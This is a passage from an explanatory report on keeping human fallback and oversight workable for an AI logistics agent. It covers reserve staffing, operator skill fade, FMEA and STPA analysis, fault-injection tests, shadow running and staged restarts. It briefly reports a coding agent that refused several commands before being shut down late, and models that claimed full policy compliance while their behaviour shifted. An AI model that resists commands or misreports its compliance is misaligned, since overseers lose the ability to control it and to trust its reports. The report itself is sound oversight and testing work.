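Some cases will still reach their deadline without an answer. When this happened to Waymo's cars, they waited, sometimes in a traffic lane. Smith argues that a car that pauses in active traffic should not count as having reached a safe stop. The distributor's equivalent of a safe stop might be a night of refrigerated storage at the terminal, which is safe for one container. If 120 containers need power and the terminal has only 40 connections, this default will fail for 80 of them. The harness has to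 count how many containers can use each default and have a second default ready for the rest.

Reserve staff help much more if the planners group the cases first. The distributor would need 18 people to settle 120 separate cases within 110 minutes. It would need only four people to make ten joint decisions, so two reserves would be enough. If the reserves took an hour to join, each could make only one decision before the deadline, and the distributor would need four of them. A warehouse manager or former planner could serve as a reserve if they already have a login, the authority to decide and recent practice.

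The distributor can also slow the arrival of new work. The agent should postpone any route change meant only to save money, but keep placing regular orders for goods that arrive by other routes. The distributor should also send supermarkets one message about possible delays before they start phoning. A five-minute call about each of the 120 containers would take ten hours of the planners' time.

### How people lose the skill

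Extra people are of little use if they no longer know how to reroute a container. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator, who must also take over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of monitoring. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong.

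Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have that experience. The distributor's current planners probably rerouted containers themselves before the company adopted the agent. A planner who joins next year may only ever approve the agent's routes.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites evidence from medicine of skill loss. After doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without it. The study was observational, and other researchers have disputed that the AI caused the drop.

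Bauer also gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill:

h_min = γ / (φπ + γ)

People gain skill at the rate φπh, where φ is how quickly they learn from failures, π is how often the AI fails, and h is the share of cases they work through. They lose skill at the rate γ(1 − h), where γ is how quickly unused skill fades. Their skill holds steady when the two rates are equal.

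The formula implies that people have to work through a larger share of cases as the AI improves, because they see fewer failures to learn from. Bauer credits this "reliability paradox" to a paper on human fallback by Singh et al. (2026). With Bauer's figures, the required share is 75% for software development, where the AI fails in 30% of cases, and 92% for radiology, where it fails in 10%.

If skill at the distributor fades as fast as failures build it (φ = γ), the planners have to work through 91% of decisions when the agent gets 10% wrong. When it gets 1% wrong, they have to work through 99%, or 396 of the 400 each day, so the agent would save them almost no work.

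The paradox depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures. A planner who checks a correct route may also learn, for example, which ports have refrigerated space. Bauer considers this in a variant of the model. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the requirement for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. For the distributor, the requirement would be about 65% with a 10% error rate and 66% with a 1% error rate, so the paradox almost disappears.

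Bauer thinks people learn much less than that from checking, and cites a study of how an AI's suggestions affected inexperienced readers of medical images, who rated 79.7% of cases correctly in one condition but only 19.8% in another. That study measured how well people judged the images, not what they learned, so it doesn't settle how much checking teaches them. The model also leaves out training and simulated cases. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and sells a book on related work. The formula is a useful warning that a better agent gives people less practice with failures, but its percentages are not staffing targets.

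Planners have time for a modest amount of practice. If each planner settled four cases a day before seeing the agent's answer, this would take two of their 16 hours. Practice and ordinary alarms together would still fill less than half their day. The cases should include difficult reroutes and some old cases with known errors, which let planners learn from failures without making the agent worse. Nobody has measured how much such practice is enough in freight.

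### When a written fallback is not enough

Many companies name human control as their fallback without checking whether people could do the work. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The human process needs enough staff who can still work without the AI and who practise often. Shelby calls the fallback fictional if a company has closed the manual process or let it decay. The paper is an argument about UK financial firms and does not test the claim with data.

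Two cyberattacks in 2025 show what manual work can cost in food distribution. The British retailer Marks & Spencer lost the use of important systems in April and stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. It told investors in May that food availability had fallen and that working manually had increased waste and logistics costs. It expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other measures. In June, United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American grocery wholesaler, took systems offline after an attack and used workarounds to keep supplying some customers. It later estimated its lost sales at $350–400 million.

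These cases give Shelby only partial support. People did keep some food moving, so the fallback worked in part, but it carried less and cost more. Some of the losses, such as those from closed online shops, had nothing to do with manual skill. A real test of the claim would require knowing how many staff could still do the work manually and how often they had practised, and neither company has disclosed this. An attack may also leave people with less to work with than a failed agent would, because it can take away the stock records and ordering screens that planners need.

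Waymo is a harder case for the claim. Its remote assistants were on duty and answered questions from cars every day, so they appear to have met all of Shelby's conditions under normal demand. The fallback still failed because too many cars needed it at once. A company therefore needs enough staff for the largest event it intends to survive.

A fallback can also be a partial control. The distributor's two planners can settle 14 of the 120 containers before the deadline if they take them one at a time, about 72 if they group them, and all 120 if two trained reserves are ready to start immediately. The distributor's fallback plan should state, next to the word "planner", how many containers can be settled in time, and the distributor should recalculate that number whenever someone leaves.

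## Testing the fallback and returning control to the agent

The distributor can calculate how many containers people can settle in time, but it has to test the fallback to confirm that number. A test may reveal that a reserve planner's login has expired, or that the base-stock rule still uses last year's lead time. The distributor also needs test results to decide when to return control to the agent.

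### Finding faults on paper

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering, can find faults before anyone runs the system. Engineers take the parts one at a time and work out how each could fail, what would follow and whether anyone would notice. They often score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

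Suppose the distributor's stock feed froze two days ago at 700 cases, and 200 cases have left the warehouse since. The FMEA row might look like this, with invented scores.

| Question | Stale stock feed |
|---|---|
| Failure | The feed repeats an old figure with a new download time |
| Likely cause | The program that exports warehouse scans has stopped |
| Effect | The agent orders 200 cases too few, and stock runs short nine days later |
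| Existing check | A range check, which accepts 700 |
| Score | Severity 6 × frequency 4 × detection 9 = 216 |
| Remedy | Send the time of the last scan with each figure, and block orders when it is over four hours old |
| Score after the remedy | 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 |
| Test | Freeze the feed for five hours and see whether the harness blocks the order |

The distributor can use published lists for ideas about what could fail. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists failures in eleven layers, from hardware to the agent's reasoning, including monitoring that fails silently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) pairs common failures of AI systems with warning signs and controls.

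The multiplied score can mislead because a rare fault that could make customers ill might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, less than the repaired stock feed. The distributor should therefore rank faults by severity first. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to the alerts from a running agent system. Alerts at the most severe level stop automated processing, those at the next level require human review, and those at the two lower levels are sampled or handled automatically.

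In 220 runs on synthetic audit documents, this sorting sent only 2% of findings to people. But the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberate errors from clean ones, because faulty connections between parts of the system hid the difference. The small workload therefore does not prove that people saw the errors that mattered. A distributor should repair such connections before drawing conclusions from tests with injected faults.

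FMEA starts from a broken part and can miss losses that occur when every part works. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, starts from the losses. Analysts list what must not happen, diagram who controls what and with which feedback, then identify how each control action could be unsafe and what could lead to that. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA's four standard types of unsafe action to an AI coding agent. In one example, an engineer shuts the agent down too late, after it has refused several commands.

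Here is the STPA row for one control action, placing the day's order, while the stock feed is stale.

| Type of unsafe action | At the distributor |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The harness blocks the order because the data are old, and nothing replaces it |
| Taken | The agent orders 200 cases too few |
| Too early or too late | The corrected figure arrives after the supplier's 4 p.m. deadline for changes |
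| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The harness repeats last week's order for days after sales have changed |

The first type exposes a problem with the FMEA remedy, because blocking the order also causes a shortage. The base-stock rule can't supply a replacement order because it reads the same feed. It would be better to require the harness to block the agent's order, repeat last week's order by 3 p.m. and ask a planner to arrange a stock count before the next day's order.

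Researchers have begun to use STPA on agents that call tools. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied it to an agent that reschedules meetings. They listed what each affected person values, turned each value into a possible loss, and derived rules that a program outside the agent could enforce. One rule requires an email to every attendee after each change. The distributor could similarly require a message to the supermarket whenever a delivery time changes.

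A checking program found ways for a formal model of the calendar agent to leak private data, but it found none once the rules were added. The researchers had not yet implemented enforcement in a working agent, so this is evidence only about the rules' logic.

A language model can draft these analyses, but the drafting tool can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards, including emailing a report with unresolved validation errors.

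### What to measure

Suppose the distributor freezes the terminal's feed at 9:55 a.m. in a simulation, with these invented results.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-handover rate | Missed handovers ÷ all cases that should have gone to a person | 3 of 50, or 6% |
| False-alarm rate | Unnecessary handovers ÷ all cases the agent would have handled correctly | 14 of 350, or 4% |
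| Time to a safe state | From the fault until every affected shipment is secure | 90 minutes |
| Share left half-finished | Interrupted sequences neither completed nor reversed by their deadline ÷ all interrupted sequences | 2 of 12, or 17% |
| Time to human decision | From the handover to a recorded decision | Median 25 minutes, slowest 110 |
| Loss per event | Fees, spoiled food and extra staff time | $6,300 |

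The distributor has to read the first two measures together, because an agent can avoid missing any handovers by handing over everything. The distributor should also report the slowest decision and the largest loss, since one spoiled container can barely change an average.

A count of fallbacks is of little use without a measure of how much the system operated, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test drivers or systems ended self-driving mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times higher.

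Missed handovers are hard to count in live use because nobody sees them when they happen. The detector described earlier passes 23 of 400 daily decisions to planners and misses an average of about 0.8 unfamiliar decisions per day. If planners check 20 of the other 377 decisions each day, they will find a missed handover about once every 24 working days. Tests with injected faults are faster because the testers know in advance which cases the agent should hand over.

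### From replay to live drills

The distributor runs the cheapest tests first, and each later test exposes it to more risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for automated controllers, in which the operator tests monitoring and the return to the old system before full release.

In a replay test, the distributor gives the agent the records of a past disruption in their original order, without showing it what came later. This tests whether the harness raises an alarm and how soon the agent hands over control. It can't show how suppliers would have reacted to different decisions. For example, if a planner booked space at one port in 2024 and the agent now chooses another, the records don't show whether the second port had space.

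Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, worked out what an operator can learn from logs before changing an agent. Replaying the logs is exact only up to the first step where the new behaviour differs from the old. If the new rule stops the agent there, the operator can assign a cost to the stop. If the agent continues past that step, the operator needs similar logged cases, new runs or a worst-case estimate.

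The researchers tested this on an agent working in an isolated computer environment. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two proposed rules met the safety requirement, because both rules let the agent try again after a refusal and the log contained no refusals. They then restored the saved state at each refusal and ran the agent only from that point. This gave the same decisions as live tests and needed half as many calls to the agent. The distributor can restore its own software this way, but it cannot restore a carrier's capacity or a supplier's patience.

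The log also has to record when harm occurred. If it shows only that a container spoiled, nobody can tell whether an earlier stop would have saved it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, leaving out the timing raised the upper bound on the harm rate by up to 2.5 times.

A language model may also have read about a famous disruption during training, so the distributor should include events that never made the news.

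In simulation, testers can freeze a feed, delay a reply or remove half a list, and repeat the same fault after each repair. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) groups such faults into wrong content, bad timing and broken formats. The fault-injection results described earlier suggest starting with plausible wrong values and incomplete lists. Testers should also combine faults, such as a closed port, a frozen feed and an absent planner. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the log so nobody mistakes it for a real one.

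A simulation cannot show reactions that its designers left out. If every simulated carrier answers within five minutes, the agent will seem to reroute containers quickly.

In **shadow running**, the agent receives live data and proposes actions, but the harness blocks them all and the planners work as before. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), shadow running can measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) adds that it reveals missing data, unnecessary handovers and employees' unrecorded corrections.

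The agent's proposals aren't carried out, so the distributor never learns whether a carrier would have accepted them. The planner's orders also change the stock that later proposals are based on. If the agent proposes 300 cases on Monday and the planner orders 100, Tuesday's stock position reflects her order, and the distributor can't fairly judge the agent's plan for the week. A disagreement between the agent and the planner also doesn't show which of them was right.

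**Limited release.** The distributor lets the agent act on a few products or one route, with low caps. Carriers and suppliers now respond to its real decisions, but the test cannot show what happens in a surge. If the agent handles 5% of the containers, a closure that strands 120 containers would include only 6 of the agent's, which two planners can easily settle.

In a live drill, the distributor switches the agent off for a few hours to see whether the base-stock rule and the planners keep goods moving. This extends chaos engineering, in which companies inject faults into running systems. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) names Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft among its users. Companies using it first define what should stay normal during the fault. The distributor could define normal as every order going out by 4 p.m. and every container having a truck. Somebody should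 have the authority to end the drill if food is at risk.

A drill can reveal expired logins and forgotten tasks, and a distributor with enough reserve staff on duty can add invented cases to imitate a surge. However, a drill cannot reproduce rival importers competing for the same refrigerated space, and it will make staff look better prepared than they are if they know the date.

The distributor will probably adjust its thresholds after each test, and will then need new cases to check them. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the policy that requires the least human review while meeting a reliability target, freeze it, and test it on cases they did not use to choose it. They applied this method to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right on their own. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people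 to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. A distributor that compared only the agents' accuracy would miss such a difference in its planners' workload.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the distributor runs 300 independent trials in which the agent should hand over, and the agent does so every time. If the true missed-handover rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The distributor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

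After n trials without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan tests of agents that configure computer networks. Its pilot found no damage to other services, but each arrangement had at most 20 runs, and the upper limit on the damage rate is still about 14% after 20 clean runs.

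A single missed handover raises the number of trials needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Ordinary decisions don't count towards either number, because the agent has no reason to hand them over. With 4 unfamiliar cases a day, shadow running would take 75 working days to collect 300. Even a 1% miss rate would mean about one missed handover among 120 stranded containers.

The calculation also fails if the trials resemble one another. A tester can turn one port closure into 300 cases by changing container numbers, times and the wording of the notice. If the agent recognises the closure in one case, it will probably recognise it in most of the others, so the later cases add little information.

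*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction to test prompts made from the same template:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases made from each event, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, a set of 300 clean trials gives these limits.

| Events × variants | Effective trials | Upper limit on the missed-handover rate |
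|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 × 10 | 55 | 5% |
| 10 × 30 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 × 300 | 2 | 78% |

These limits are approximate, and the distributor has to estimate ρ, which it can't do from a single event. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that with only one source of test items, no method can estimate from the sample how much results vary between sources. The 300 variants can show how reliably the agent handles that closure, but not what it would do in a flood or after a carrier's bankruptcy.

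A test set can't include events that nobody foresaw, so the 1% limit applies only to the kinds of events the distributor sampled. The distributor can get a rough idea of performance outside that range by asking an outsider to design a drill in secret, or by keeping one whole type of event out of development. Dip and colleagues' harness, for example, prevented far fewer wrong answers on new kinds of fault than on those in their main experiment.

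The distributor can also test the loss of each function without specifying a cause. A procedure for handling containers whose position nobody can confirm would work after a port closure, a cyberattack or an event nobody planned for. In similar tests, the distributor could remove the stock data, the carriers' replies, the agent or one of the planners.

### Returning control to the agent

When the port reopens after three days, the agent's data is three days old. Planners have moved containers, and last week's orders have gone out again for some products. If the agent restarted immediately, it might reorder the same goods or cancel a truck that a planner had booked.

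A named person should first confirm that the cause is known. The port authority's notice explains the closure, but the terminal's frozen feed may have failed for another reason. If a feed recovers and nobody knows why, it can fail again in the same way, so the agent should not yet rely on it alone.

Staff then reconcile the data by comparing the stock figures with a count, the container positions with the shipping lines' records, and the orders in the system with those the suppliers hold. They also recheck every decision the agent made between the last good reading and the handover.

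Someone then has to complete or reverse each interrupted reroute, or assign it to a planner. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's actions at different points and compared what had happened with what the system had recorded. In 100 crashes that came after an action had taken effect, a version without reconciliation made no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome of any of the 100 actions. For the distributor, a request identifier can prevent a second truck booking without confirming that the first one exists.

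Reconciliation slows the system and can leave actions unresolved. Xu's full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when the researcher blocked it from saving evidence. The slower speed should matter little for 400 decisions a day, but a planner would need to resolve the remaining actions. The experiment used simulated services that honoured identifiers, and many carriers may not honour them.

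Finally, the distributor revises the operating limits. It might decide to check port notices every 15 minutes, or to hold bookings when a strike vote is announced. Some limits may still block the agent after the port reopens. If the backlog keeps lead times at 14 days, planners keep handling products on that route, because the agent may act alone only when lead times are 12 days or less.

### A staged restart

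The agent should get its permissions back in steps. It can start by only proposing actions, then act within tight caps, and then return to its normal limits. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has similar stages and recommends that operators check how often people agree with the agent, how often they override it, and whether results hold across shifts. It leaves the thresholds to the operator. The distributor might require 60 consecutive uncorrected reroute proposals before letting the agent act. The agent should also receive the backlog in small batches, so that an error does not affect every waiting container.

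The threshold for resuming has to be stricter than the threshold for stopping. Suppose the agent stops when its port data are more than 120 minutes old, and at ten hourly checks the data are 150, 110, 130, 100, 125, 90, 60, 40, 25 and 20 minutes old. If the agent resumed as soon as the age fell below 120 minutes, it would stop three times and restart three times. If it had to wait for two checks in a row below 30 minutes, it would stop once and restart at the tenth check.

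Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Here it keeps the agent in reduced mode for nine hours, compared with three under the single threshold. The longer wait is usually worthwhile because each switch can leave work half-finished and make orders fluctuate. But the stricter threshold has to be achievable. If the port's data are never less than 40 minutes old on a normal day, the agent will never leave reduced mode.

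### When a model or tool changes

A new model can make different decisions from the old one even with the same instructions. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, ran 5,760 tests of whether agents followed policies in 12 regulated fields. They switched between three open-weight models but kept the agent's memory and rules the same. Only some of the switches changed the agent's behaviour significantly. Every model reported full compliance with the policy, so the distributor can't test a new model by asking whether it understands the limits.

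Replacing a model with a newer one can also make an existing system perform worse. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, one coding agent's score on a benchmark fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. Another agent's score fell only from 76.8% to 75.6%, which could be chance. The effect of the upgrade therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

Providers sometimes change a model without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a program written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a hidden change at the provider, but their test was small and manual, and ordinary variation in the model's output could also explain the failure. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, recording it with every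 decision and replaying a set of past faults at each update.

*RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a new set from different conditions, and counting how often the type of outcome changes. If 9 of 300 cases move from "ask first" to "act", the change rate is 3% and a planner can inspect all nine. The count would miss an order whose quantity grew from 300 to 3,000, because the outcome is "act" both times, so the distributor also has to compare quantities.

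Changes to tools also require new tests. If a carrier starts using "arrived at port" for ships waiting outside the harbour, the agent's old test results no longer apply to that carrier. The distributor can limit the new tests to decisions that use the carrier's status. A new model affects every decision, so the distributor has to repeat the whole test sequence, starting with replay.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model changes and reinstating it only after it passes new tests. The distributor can avoid this interruption if the provider keeps the old version available while the new one runs in shadow. Once the provider announces the old model's retirement date, the distributor should start testing early enough to finish by then. Otherwise the planners and the base-stock rule will have to take over the agent's work on that date.
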